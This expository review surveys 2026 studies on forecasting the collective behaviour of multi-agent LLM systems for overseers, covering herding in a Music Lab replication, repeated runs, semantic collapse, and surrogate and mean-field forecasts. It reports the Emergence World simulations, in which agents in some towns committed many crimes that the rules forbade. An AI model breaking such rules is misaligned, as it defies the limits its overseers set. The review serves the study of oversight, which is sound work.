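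Suppose a new format gives each player a 5% chance per round of defecting without provocation. Against a program that always cooperates, the player still cooperates 95% of the time. But if two such players meet, and both defect for the rest of the game after any defection, they cooperate only about 63% of the time over ten rounds. The 5-point drop in cooperation has grown to 37 points. If the players instead forgave each other's defections immediately, the drop would stay at 5 points.

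However, Ye and colleagues' comparison changes more than the opponent's ability to react. In games between copies, both players received the new format, so the initial change was twice as large. The instructions also described the opponent differently, as following a fixed policy in one case and as another model with the same instructions in the other. A model might cooperate more simply because its instructions suggest that the opponent will reason the same way. Some of the amplification and damping may therefore come from what the agents were told about their opponents.

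### From individual choices to a network

Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. In each of 15 rounds, the active agents could post, repost, reply or stay silent. The researchers compared personas written as bulleted lists with personas written as prose, and measured how much agents interacted with others who shared their opinion, on a scale from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (only with those who shared it).

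With GPT-5.2, the persona format hardly affected the kind of action agents took, which was the same in 99.7% of paired decisions. But agents chose the same person to repost or reply to in only 55.1%. With prose personas, they interacted with other opinion groups more often, and the measure of same-side interaction was 0.194 lower by the end. An overseer who tracked only the number of posts and replies would have missed this change.

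Larger differences between individual choices didn't always produce a larger difference in the network. With a DeepSeek model, agents took the same kind of action in only 66.3% of paired decisions and chose the same target in 14.4%, yet the measure of same-side interaction showed no clear change. The share of all interactions within opinion groups, however, rose by 7 percentage points. Whether the network stayed predictable therefore depended on which measure was being forecast.

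The experiment doesn't prove that the agents' choice of targets caused the changes in the network. It also kept every agent's opinion fixed, so small differences couldn't grow through persuasion, as they may have in the committees.

### Auditing a simulated result

Ye and colleagues propose a checklist for checking which results depend on such details. It separates changes to the system being simulated, such as who can contact whom, from changes to how the instructions describe that system, such as using lists instead of prose. Researchers write down their claim and how much a result may vary before the claim fails. They then choose which changes to test, run the tests and report the effects.

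If a result holds only in networks where like-minded people are already connected, researchers should limit the claim to such networks. If it disappears when someone reformats a persona, it probably reflects the implementation more than any social process. Ye and colleagues drew the second conclusion about their own finding that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate reliably. They called their echo-chamber result inconclusive because they hadn't defined in advance how much same-side interaction would count as an echo chamber.

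How much testing a claim needs depends on its use. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ask for modest checks when a simulation only suggests ideas, more when it is meant to explain why something happens, and the most when it guides policy. A marketplace operator using simulated sellers to decide whether to allow a new pricing agent would need the strictest tests. Repeating the simulation with new random seeds wouldn't be enough, since in the Prisoner's Dilemma 30 runs in one format didn't show what would happen in another.

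## What repeats when an AI society is run again

To find out which results of a simulation depend on chance, researchers run it several times without changing anything. Each copy of the population, which they call a parallel world, starts from the same state and develops separately. If something happens in every world, a person who had watched a few of them could have forecast it for the next one. When an outcome varies between worlds, the most anyone could have forecast is how likely each result was.

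Suppose a marketplace operator simulates the bicycle-light sellers ten times. In every run, one seller ends up with about half of all sales, but it is a different seller each time. The operator can forecast that an eleventh run will also have a dominant seller, but not which one. Ten runs also have about a 6% chance of missing an outcome that occurs in a quarter of all runs.

### Music Lab with language models

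The best-known use of parallel worlds is Music Lab, an online experiment that the sociologists Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. Visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. In eight of the worlds, they saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song, while in a ninth they saw no counts. The counts made popular songs more popular and made it harder to predict which songs would succeed.

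Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted this design to language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They tested 13 models separately, using the titles and lyrics of 48 newly generated songs that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite kinds of music. On its turn, each agent saw all 48 titles, chose four songs, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one.

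For each model, one independent world had 1,440 agents who saw no recommendation counts. In eight worlds of 720 agents, each agent saw how many recommendations every song had received so far, with the songs in random order (weak influence). In another eight worlds of 720, agents also saw the counts, but with the songs sorted from most to least recommended (strong influence).

A song's market share is its fraction of all the recommendations in its world. Eight worlds form 28 pairs, and the unpredictability of song i is the average difference in its share over those pairs:

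u_i = (1/28) Σ_{j<k} |p_j(i) − p_k(i)|,

where p_j(i) is the song's share in world j. The overall unpredictability, U, is the average of u_i over the 48 songs. For the independent world, Hashemi and colleagues repeatedly split the agents at random into two groups of 720 and compared those.

U is always small because the average song has a share of only about 2%. Multiplying U by 24 gives the fraction of recommendations that would have to go to different songs to make one world match another. For the eight non-reasoning models, U was 0.0029 without influence and 0.0292 with strong influence, or about 7% and 70% of recommendations. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were about half as unpredictable under strong influence, and the paper's averages imply a figure of about 37%.

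Making individual agents less random didn't make the worlds more alike. When Hashemi and colleagues lowered the temperature of the non-reasoning models from 1.0 to 0.7, U rose slightly, to 0.0306.

Forecasting that a few songs would take most of the recommendations would have been much easier than forecasting which songs. Inequality on the Gini scale, where 0 means that all songs have equal shares, averaged 0.45 without influence, 0.71 with weak influence and 0.79 with strong influence. Strong influence increased inequality in all 13 models.

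### Comparison with people

Non-reasoning models were more than twice as unpredictable as the people in Music Lab, while reasoning models were modestly more unpredictable on average. All 13 models exceeded the human level when influence was weak, but GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell slightly below it when influence was strong.

More capable models were also less unpredictable relative to their own independent worlds. The rank correlation with a general index of model capability was about −0.7 in both conditions. But the reasoning models averaged 32 on this index and the others 11, and with only 13 models, the effect of capability can't be separated from that of reasoning. Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to herd less on simple tasks like this one, but warn that harder tasks, conversation between agents or rewards for conforming could make them herd more.

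The human comparison is only a rough guide, because people heard the songs, chose how many to try and downloaded them instead of recommending them. People were also much more likely than most of the models to pick titles near the top of a list, even when the order was random. Part of the human herding under strong influence may be a response to position rather than popularity. If so, the models' tendency to follow popularity more closely than people do is even stronger than the figures show.

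### What the first 30 agents reveal

Before a world starts, the best available predictor of a song's success is its appeal in the independent world. Hashemi and colleagues compared this with the song's share of the first 30 agents' recommendations. The table shows how strongly each predictor correlated with market share in the influence worlds, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For the second predictor, market share counts only later recommendations.

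| Population | Weak influence: song's appeal | Weak influence: first 30 | Strong influence: song's appeal | Strong influence: first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Non-reasoning models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

The first 30 agents predicted the outcome better than the songs' appeal did for 12 of the 13 models under weak influence (all but GPT-5) and for all 13 under strong influence. The gap was widest for Gemma 3 4B, a small model, under strong influence, where the correlation was 0.12 for the songs' appeal and 0.998 for the first 30 agents.

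A forecast of the final ranking has almost the same lead time before the first agent acts as after the thirtieth, because thirty agents are only 4% of a world. Yet for many models, the forecast improves from poor to very good over that interval, because the later forecast uses information that didn't exist at the start.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Two songs start with one recommendation each, and each agent then recommends one of them with a probability equal to its current share of the recommendations. At the start, every long-run share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. But if 20 of the first 30 agents choose the first song, its share will typically settle within about 8 percentage points of 66%. The early choices are random, but each recommendation changes the share less than the one before.

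In most of Hashemi and colleagues' worlds, unpredictability levelled off or declined as recommendations accumulated, the opposite of what happens in a chaotic system. An overseer of such a system would gain little from studying the songs more carefully beforehand, but a lot from watching the first few minutes.

Some of the early agents' accuracy comes from sharing the tastes of the agents who follow, not from influence. Early observation is also less useful when a process corrects itself. To test for self-correction, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into two halves and checked whether the second half matched the songs' independent appeal more closely than the first. Among people, it did in 15 of 16 worlds. Under weak influence, for example, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77. The songs' appeal was a better guide there than the early leaders, which would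 often have misled a forecaster.

Among the models, the change varied in direction and averaged close to zero under strong influence, so early leads mostly lasted. But the worlds ended after 720 agents, and a correction might have come if they had run longer.

### Fifty agents, ten runs

Hashemi and colleagues' agents each acted once and never spoke to one another. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a society of fifty interacting agents ten times. The agents had different personas and their own written memories, and they could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group discussions. They had no task. All the agents used the same model, and every run began with identical personas and empty memories, so only random draws and the timing of the agents' turns could make the runs differ.

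Of 37 measures of the society, 32 were stable across the runs. Alisch and colleagues called a measure stable if its standard deviation across runs was less than 0.71 times its average. This is a lenient test, because a measure that averages 10 could pass while typically varying by 7. But among the 31 measures that the paper plots, the median standard deviation was only 17% of the average. The five unstable measures, such as the tendency to talk to agents from the same region, were all close to zero. Even small variation is large relative to an average near zero, so an overseer might still forecast correctly that these tendencies would be weak.

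Every run followed the same general pattern. The agents first contacted many others, then kept talking to only a few of them. Alisch and colleagues counted a pair as lasting if the two agents were in contact for at least seven hours in a row. On average, 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs met this threshold in each run.

Forecasting which pairs would last was much harder. The table compares the number of pairs that recurred with the number expected under two chance models. The simpler model treats every pair as equally likely to last. The stricter one keeps each agent's number of lasting partners in each run but shuffles who those partners are, because two very sociable agents would often end up together by chance.

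| Lasting pair in at least | Observed | Simple chance model | Stricter chance model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run | 544 | 605 | 549 |
| 2 runs | 174 | 168 | 189 |
| 3 runs | 56 | 30 | 53 |
| 4 runs | 23 | 3.5 | 12 |
| 5 runs | 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

Twenty-three pairs lasted in four or more runs, about twice as many as the stricter model predicts, so something about those agents drew them together. But 370 of the 544 pairs lasted in only one run, and even a pair that formed in four of the ten runs would probably not form in the next. Studying all ten runs would allow someone to forecast the shape of the network in an eleventh quite well, but would help only slightly in forecasting most of the individual friendships.

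### Forecasts from early contact

Agents' early messages were a better guide than similar personalities to whether a pair would last. Similar personalities didn't make a pair more likely to last. Alisch and colleagues scored the emotions and character traits expressed in messages from the first two hours of contact. Pairs whose scores were both unusual and alike became lasting pairs at a rate of just over 5% per hour, compared with 4.2% for all pairs that were talking.

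This advantage is small, and it added nothing to a forecast that already accounted for how much the two agents talked in those hours. An overseer could therefore get the same forecast by counting messages. The longer a pair kept talking, the easier it also became to predict whether they would continue. After seven hours of talking without a break, the chance that they would continue for another hour was about 90%.

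Alisch and colleagues also forecast individual agents' actions from the emotions and traits in their written reasoning. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), forecasts of whether an agent would contact old partners, new ones, both or nobody scored 0.65 one hour ahead and 0.28 six hours ahead. Much of this came from each agent's stable habits, which had a long forecast horizon. After the researchers removed the habits, the remaining signal, loosely the agent's mood, halved every 60 to 90 minutes.

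An agent's habits depend partly on what it has experienced. In a separate test, Alisch and colleagues swapped memories between an agent with an authoritarian persona and twenty others. Giving an ordinary agent the authoritarian agent's memories moved its answers on a set of personality tests about 60% of the way towards the authoritarian agent's, slightly further than swapping personas did. Memories differ from run to run, so a forecaster who knows only the personas lacks a large part of what will shape later behaviour. However, all twenty swaps involved the same authoritarian agent, and a less extreme one might have had less effect.

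### A different model or set of personas

The finding about recurring pairs holds only for the main configuration. With the same personas but a different model, Llama 4 Scout, 11 pairs lasted in three or more of ten runs, and none lasted in four. The stricter chance model predicted 21 pairs lasting in three or more runs, about twice as many. Three other sets of personas also showed no more recurring pairs than expected by chance. Those sets had only five runs each, too few to detect an effect of the original size, but their counts were below the chance level.

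How hard it is to forecast which pairs of agents will stay in touch depends on the configuration. Agents in the main configuration kept about three lasting partners each, while agents that used Gemini 3.8 Flash kept 39 of a possible 49. When most pairs stay in touch, forecasting that a given pair will do so is easy and reveals little about the two agents. The stability of the 32 measures also applies only to repeated runs of one configuration, so an overseer who changed the model would need a new set of runs.

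### Conversations that narrow

Conversations among language models may also become more predictable in content as they go on. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds with no topic, goal or outside information. They did this three times with each of five models. They converted each ten-round block of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far each block was from the first. A distance of 0 means the same content.

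The distance rose at first, then levelled off. Over the last 500 rounds it averaged only 0.19, although the agents kept using new words. Separate runs also stayed fairly close to one another. Reddit discussions that Kong and colleagues matched to the models' conversations by topic and length covered a wider range.

None of thirteen kinds of intervention, including mixing different models, removing the agents' memories and adding random material every 30 rounds, reliably widened the range of coherent content. The same levelling off appeared when a single model responded only to its own text, so it doesn't require a group. Kong and colleagues suggest that each model repeats the patterns that already dominate the conversation, which makes them more dominant.

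Kong and colleagues also used the first 50 rounds of each conversation to forecast where it would level off. The average error was 0.060, while the average distances in the last 500 rounds had a standard deviation of 0.056 across the 15 runs. Someone who had seen earlier runs and guessed 0.19 every time might therefore have done just as well. Here, unlike in the song experiment, repeated runs may be more useful for forecasting than early observation.

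Two discussions can stay close in content and still reach opposite decisions, so these results don't necessarily contradict those in the previous section, where committees' views drifted apart after a rewording. One committee may conclude that a vaccine should be compulsory because the benefits outweigh the loss of freedom, and another that it should be voluntary because they don't. The two texts discuss the same topic in much the same words, so their embeddings would probably be close. An overseer might then be able to forecast what a committee will discuss in round 500 but not how it will vote.

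The two experiments also differed in their tasks, since the committees had to choose among three policies and Kong and colleagues' agents had nothing to decide. Conversations also did not all narrow towards the same content. In a comparison of four models, all shifted towards asking questions, but two moved towards more collectivist language and two towards more individualist language. A forecast of the late stages therefore depends on which model is used.

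### One published run per model

Many studies of AI societies report only one run of each configuration. A prominent example is Emergence World, a simulated town built by the company Emergence AI. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five towns that ran for 15 days with ten agents each. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used all four. The agents could talk, trade, vote on laws and commit crimes, which the rules forbade but nobody punished. They died if they ran out of energy. The table combines the paper's survival figures with crime counts from the company's own summary, also titled *Emergence World*.

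| Town | Survivors out of 10 | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within about 4 days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 |

Angelo (2026) presented these results as a ranking of the models in the headline *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*. Akkil and colleagues say explicitly that the results don't support a ranking.

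One run can show that an outcome is possible. A town of Grok agents can die out in four days, for example, which matters to anyone planning to use such agents. But one run is weak evidence of how likely that outcome is, since something with a 5% chance can still happen on the first run. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town and ran it three times under the same rules with a later Grok model. The runs ended with 0 to 33 crimes and two to seven survivors.

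Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and report that the numbers varied but each town's general character stayed the same. They published one representative run of each, without the number of runs or the spread of results. The gap between 0 and 683 crimes is so large that the choice of model probably explains most of it. Claude's 0 and GPT-5-mini's 2 could easily differ by chance, and the GPT-5-mini agents also had less time to commit crimes.

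The mixed town shows why more detailed conclusions need more runs. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in the Grok-only town but in 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the better-behaved majority restrained them. If so, a forecast that added up the behaviour of the single-model towns would have been wrong about the mixed one. But the 0.4% figure comes from three agents in one published run, and their particular roles and neighbours may also have affected it.

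### Does the first week predict the rest?

Akkil and colleagues ask whether the first hours or days of a deployment are enough to forecast where it is heading. They report that within the first week the towns had clearly diverged and their general outcomes were essentially fixed, and they conclude that early warning looks achievable.

The evidence for this is weak. Two of the five towns died out by the end of the first week, leaving nothing more to forecast. In the mixed town, crime rose steeply and then levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, so extending the early trend would have greatly overestimated the number of crimes. Emergence AI also describes sudden tipping points, after which coordination either takes hold or collapses. Such a system could look healthy until shortly before it fails, and Emergence AI warns that overseers who monitor a system and then intervene may be too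 slow.

The comparison also can't show what early observation adds. If every town run by the same model turns out much the same way, a person who has seen earlier runs can forecast the outcome from the model's name before the first day. Early observation improves that forecast only when runs of the same model end differently and the first days indicate how each one will end. The song experiment met this condition, because different songs won in different worlds of the same model, and the winners could usually be predicted from the first 30 agents. A similar test of Emergence World would need many runs of each town, with forecasts made after a few days and scored against what happened later.

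## Forecasting a group from measurements of its members

Running a society of agents many times shows how often each outcome occurs, but a developer must repeat the runs whenever the model or instructions change. It takes less computation to measure how one agent responds to its surroundings and then calculate what a group of such agents would do. These measurements are hard to make with people, who remember earlier questions and may behave differently in a laboratory, but a developer can put a language model in exactly the same situation thousands of times and count its answers.

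### Measuring one agent

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, used this approach to predict how far a post spreads on a simulated social network of 1,000 agents. A few randomly chosen agents, the seeds, share the post at the start. Each time another of an agent's contacts shares it, a small language model, Mistral 7B, answers yes or no to whether the agent will share it too. The prompt contains the post, the number of accounts the agent follows (k), the number of those that support the post (m), and an instruction to act as a user who wants to maximise engagement. Agents can't undo a share.

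The response f(m, k) is the chance that an agent shares when m of its k contacts have shared. Baumann and Starnini gave the model the same prompt 200 times for each combination of m and k and counted the yes answers, which gives a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. Covering every number of contacts in their networks, up to 155, took about two million queries for each of four political posts.

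An agent that declines gets another chance when the next contact shares. Its chance of having shared by the time m contacts have done so is one minus the chance that it declined every time:

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k)).

If f is 0.05 with one sharing contact and 0.5 with two, F(2, k) is 1 − 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.525.

### From one agent to a thousand

A mean-field calculation replaces the behaviour of each contact with an average probability, q, that a contact ends up sharing. The value of q determines how many sharing contacts an agent is likely to have, and therefore how likely the agent is to share. Every agent is also somebody's contact, so this probability must equal q. A solution is a value of q that reproduces itself, like the correct public forecast in the traffic example.

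Suppose every agent has five contacts, and f is 0.05, 0.5, 0.9, 1 and 1 for one to five sharing contacts. When we consider an agent as somebody's contact, only its four other contacts could have persuaded it earlier. If s is the share of seeds, then

q = s + (1 − s) Σ_m C(4, m) q^m (1 − q)^(4−m) F(m, 5),

where C(4, m) is the number of ways to choose m of the four contacts. To solve this, put q = 0 into the right-hand side, put the result back in, and repeat. With 8% seeds, q goes to 8%, 10.9% and 12.6%, and eventually settles at about 17%. The same sum over all five contacts then shows that about 22% of agents end up sharing. With 9% seeds, q keeps rising until everyone shares. The tipping point is at about 8.5%.

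In a real network, agents have different numbers of contacts. The full calculation averages over the agents and gives well-connected ones more weight, because more links lead to them. It also assumes that an agent's contacts are rarely connected to each other, which isn't true of close groups of friends.

Baumann and Starnini compared these predictions with full simulations, in which the language model made every decision. They defined the tipping point as the share of seeds at which a post reaches half the agents. In a random network with about five contacts per agent, the simulated tipping points ranged from 5.9% to 20.6%, depending on the post, and the predicted ones from 5.8% to 21.1%. In a network with a few highly connected hubs, the simulated tipping points ranged from 5.6% to 14.7% and the predicted ones from 4.4% to 13.3%. Two of the posts spread slightly more easily than predicted.

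These forecasts give the average over many runs. Near a tipping point, a post may reach most of the network in one run and die out in the next, so a trajectory forecast can fail there even if f is exactly right. Errors in f also have the largest effect there. In the example with five contacts, lowering f(2, 5) from 0.5 to 0.465, a decrease of one standard error with 200 queries, raises the tipping point to 9.3%. If 9% of agents are seeds, the forecast then drops from all agents to about 26% of them.

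### Two of ten or twenty of a hundred

Mistral 7B shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. Under many older theories of how behaviour spreads, the response would be the same in both cases, because they assume that people respond to the fraction of their contacts who have already adopted a behaviour. With 20 contacts, an agent became more likely than not to share once 28% to 34% of them had, but with 152 contacts it needed only 8% to 12%.

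To see how much this matters, Baumann and Starnini averaged the response over all values of k, keeping only the fraction m/k, and repeated the calculation. For the network with hubs, it predicted that every post would take over from 1% seeds or fewer. Agents with at least ten contacts, who need a smaller fraction, made up 11% of that network but 94% of the average, because the average gave every value of k equal weight. Weighting each value by the number of agents who had it reduced the typical error in the final share, averaged over all posts and networks, from 14 percentage points to 9.

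The forecast can also underestimate how far a post spreads. In a sparse network, "Everybody should have the right to own a gun" spread from the 1.6% of agents seeded with it to about 73%. Agents with one sharer among three contacts shared this post 82% of the time, but the averaged response put the chance at 45%, so the forecast missed the cascade. No single correction factor could fix both errors, because they run in opposite directions.

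De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia had earlier found that when every agent sees all the others, agents follow a given majority less strongly as the group grows. A response measured in one large group therefore may not apply to agents who see only a few others. When Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the response of one with 155 contacts, the calculation failed completely. Starting from 0.5% of agents, every post took over if agents responded to the fraction of sharers, and posts hardly spread if they responded to the number.

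The design partly guaranteed the accurate predictions. The agents had no memory and saw only the post, m and k, so a measurement that covered these covered everything the agents could respond to. The study also used one small model, one prompt and a single yes-or-no decision, and its agents never learned. Suppose the agent selling bicycle lights has a dozen rivals, each with ten possible prices. If it responds to every rival separately, there are a trillion combinations to measure. Ten measurements would be enough if it responded only to the lowest price, but the marketplace operator would first have to establish that nothing else affects it.

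### Larger groups can be easier to forecast

When agents have a short memory, researchers can measure how they respond to everything they could remember. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied agents who meet in random pairs and each choose one of two words. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, so it can have 1,365 different memories. Flint and colleagues recorded the probability of each word for every memory, then simulated large groups by drawing choices from these probabilities. This surrogate model takes less computation than running the language model, and its results closely matched those of direct simulations. A memory of ten meetings would have required about 1.4 million measurements.

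In one test, GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African". A single agent with an empty memory had no clear preference, but groups of three settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs, groups of ten in 72.0%, groups of 100 in 98.1% and groups of 1,000 in practically all. A forecast of "African" is therefore only a little better than chance for three agents but almost certain to be right for 1,000. A few chance choices at the start can decide the outcome in a small group, but they average out in a large one, where a slight tendency towards one word determines the result.

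The mean-field calculation for a very large group tracks the share x_k of agents that have memory k:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

Here P_k(i, j) is the chance that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents whose memory changes from k to something else, and the second counts agents whose memory changes to k. In most cases the solution ends with everyone using the same word. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

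The preference of a single agent with an empty memory poorly predicted the group's preference. Across four models and eleven pairs of words, groups sometimes strengthened the single agent's preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes developed a preference when the single agent had none. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". An overseer who had tested only one agent, or a group of four, would have forecast the wrong word for the larger groups.

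Large groups aren't always predictable. Some large Llama groups never agreed on a word, and in the games with random payoffs described earlier, adding players made play less stable. Flint and colleagues also tested only groups whose agents all used the same model, could meet any other member and gained from agreeing.

### Rules fitted to recorded discussions

When agents exchange free text, nobody can list every situation they might face. El, Paeng and colleagues instead recorded more than 10,000 group discussions and fitted a simple rule to them (*Physics of Agents*, 2026). Most groups had 32 agents, who spent eight rounds discussing a maths question with two possible answers or a political statement. Each agent received messages from some contacts it tended to agree with and some it tended to disagree with.

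The rule comes from the Ising model, which physicists use to explain how neighbouring atoms in a magnet line up. An agent agrees with a statement in the next round with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−h)),

where h adds up the agent's own leaning and the pull of each contact's current opinion. Suppose an agent has no leaning of its own, and each friendly contact adds 0.5 to h by agreeing or subtracts 0.5 by disagreeing. If three agree and one disagrees, h is 1 and P is 73%. In the fitted rules, friendly contacts had much more influence than unfriendly ones, which helps explain why most groups moved towards consensus.

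El and colleagues scored the rule by balanced accuracy, which weights changed and unchanged opinions equally. Always predicting no change from one round to the next scores 50%. The fitted rule scored 75% to 86% one round ahead, but 61% to 77% when it predicted all eight rounds from the initial opinions alone. Its advantage over simpler rules also shrank. For Gemma agents answering maths questions in unfamiliar networks, it beat a rule based on the group's average opinion by 8 percentage points one round ahead, but by only 0.1 points over whole discussions. Similar scores for a mixed group of 64 GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4 agents suggest that the method isn't limited to small or older models.

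The rule was better at forecasting how common each type of outcome would be. El and colleagues sorted groups into five types, such as those that kept their initial majority and those that reversed it. The predicted share of each type was off by about 3 percentage points on average for maths questions and 5 for political statements. But this doesn't show that the rule can predict which outcome a particular group will have. Reruns with the same agents, question and network often ended differently, as in the parallel worlds of the previous section, so even a perfect rule couldn't always have predicted one group's outcome.

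### Better for individuals, worse for the group

Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested whether predicting each agent more accurately improves a group forecast. The tests used 9,455 of El and colleagues' recorded runs as well as new experiments. Itkin measured individual predictions by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, measured in nats. A prediction that gives the correct outcome a 90% chance has a log loss of 0.105 nats, and one that gives it a 50% chance has a log loss of 0.693. For groups, Itkin measured the error in the mean opinion, which runs from −1 if everyone disagrees to 1 if everyone agrees.

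Adding the opinions of an agent's contacts to a surrogate that already used the group's average opinion improved individual predictions in all 16 combinations of model, question type and test. On new questions, it also reduced the average group error by about 0.03. When the type of network was also new, it was unclear whether the group forecast improved, though the improvement was clearer when the surrogates included information about the questions and personas. Adding past opinions slightly improved individual predictions further but had no clear effect on group forecasts.

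In one case the two rankings were exactly opposite. The table shows three surrogates for Llama agents discussing political statements in new types of network. Lower is better in both columns.

| What the surrogate uses besides the agent's own opinions and the round | Individual log loss | Group error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| The group's average opinion | 0.183 | 0.421 |
| The average and the contacts' opinions | 0.145 | 0.531 |

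Itkin chose this case because it shows a reversal, so it isn't typical. A likely reason for the reversal is that errors compound in a group forecast, as in the rollouts described earlier, but a surrogate that ignores other agents can't pass an error from one agent to the next.

### What individual accuracy guarantees

There is a mathematical limit on how wrong the group forecast can be. Let ε be the surrogate's average error per agent per round, measured as its log loss in excess of what the true probabilities would give. Let C be the correlation, also in nats per round, that remains between agents' next opinions once the recorded history is known. Such correlation can arise when several agents read the same persuasive message but the record contains only their opinions. For N agents and T rounds, the total error is

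D = T(Nε + C).

If the surrogate draws each agent's opinion independently, its forecast of the mean opinion, averaged over many runs, is wrong by at most

2√(D/2).

The 2 in front is the width of the scale from −1 to 1.

Suppose there are 32 agents and eight rounds, no correlation remains, and ε is 0.001 nats, a small error equivalent to judging a true 50% chance to be 52.2%. D is then 8 × 32 × 0.001, or 0.256, and the limit is 2√0.128, or about 0.72. If the surrogate forecasts an even split, the true average could be from 14% to 86% of agents agreeing. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would require ε to be about 50 times smaller. With ε at 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.5, the guaranteed forecast horizon is only three rounds.

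The limit describes the worst case, and the actual error may be far smaller. With 1,000 agents and the same ε, the limit reaches 2 after two rounds and excludes no possible error, although Flint and colleagues found larger groups easier to forecast. Developers also can't calculate the limit from test scores alone, because recorded runs don't show how much of the log loss comes from unavoidable randomness. They can only find out how accurate a group forecast is by comparing it with real groups.

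### More rounds ahead

Itkin made such comparisons at three, six and twelve rounds, using new discussions by Qwen and Gemma agents about four statements. Some surrogates learned from three-round recordings and others from twelve-round ones. The table shows the results over twelve rounds for surrogates that used the group's average opinion.

| Model | Log loss: short recordings | Log loss: long recordings | Group error: short recordings | Group error: long recordings |
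|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.283 | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.217 |
| Gemma | 0.263 | 0.188 | 0.091 | 0.100 |

Longer recordings made Qwen's individual opinions clearly easier to predict, but there was no sign that they improved the group forecasts. Group error increased slightly, though the increases were small enough to be due to chance.

Short recordings can also leave a longer forecast undetermined. The surrogates with a memory used each agent's opinion from two rounds earlier, or its initial opinion if the discussion had just begun. In a three-round recording these are always the same, so the data can't show which one matters. Two surrogates can fit the recording equally well but give different forecasts from the fourth round on.

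### Forecasts after three rounds

In a final experiment, Itkin compared forecasts made at the start with forecasts made after watching three rounds. Groups of 16 or 64 agents discussed 24 new statements for six rounds, and all the forecasts covered rounds four to six. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in the mean opinion, calculated from Itkin's squared errors. The two-state rule uses only the chance that an agent will agree next, given whether it agrees now. Itkin estimated this chance from old discussions for the forecasts made at the start, and from the first three rounds of the discussion itself for the later ones. The adjusted surrogate shifts all its predictions towards agreement or disagreement to fit the first three rounds.

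| Forecast | Gemma: at the start | Gemma: after 3 rounds | Qwen: at the start | Qwen: after 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Two-state rule | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Surrogate with contacts' opinions | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| The same, with past opinions | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Surrogate with contacts' opinions, adjusted | – | 0.11 | – | 0.38 |

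Every group started evenly split, so a "no change" forecast made at the start predicts a mean opinion of zero. This forecast had an error of 0.92 for Gemma, which means the Gemma groups became almost unanimous. The surrogates fitted to old discussions predicted this fairly well before the discussion began, but they were much less accurate for Qwen.

Watching three rounds improved the forecasts most for Qwen, reducing the two-state rule's error from 0.62 to 0.12. Some of this improvement comes from the shorter lead time, since the later forecasts were for one to three rounds ahead instead of four to six. By then the groups had also made most of their changes, so predicting no further change worked well for both models.

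In earlier tests, past opinions had made forecasts from the start worse for Gemma and better for Qwen, but neither effect was confirmed on the new statements. After three rounds, past opinions did reduce the surrogate's squared error for Qwen, by 12%. Its typical error was still more than twice that of predicting no change, but a developer who compared only the surrogates might have concluded that it was worth using.

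## What overseers can do with a short horizon

A forecast lets an overseer prevent something only if its horizon is longer than the time needed to notice the warning, decide what to do and act:

H > t_notice + t_decide + t_act.

The time needed to notice a problem includes the wait for the next forecast and for someone to read it. The time needed to act runs until the intervention takes effect, which can be well after someone orders it.

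Suppose the operator of the bicycle-light marketplace can forecast, six hours ahead, a price war in which sellers push each other below cost. The simulation runs every hour, so a warning may come up to an hour late. An analyst needs 30 minutes to read and check it, managers need two hours to agree on a temporary minimum price, and the sellers' programs take another 90 minutes to adopt it. The response therefore takes up to five hours, leaving at least one hour to spare. But if the warning comes at midnight and no manager sees it until eight, they will be too late to prevent the price war.

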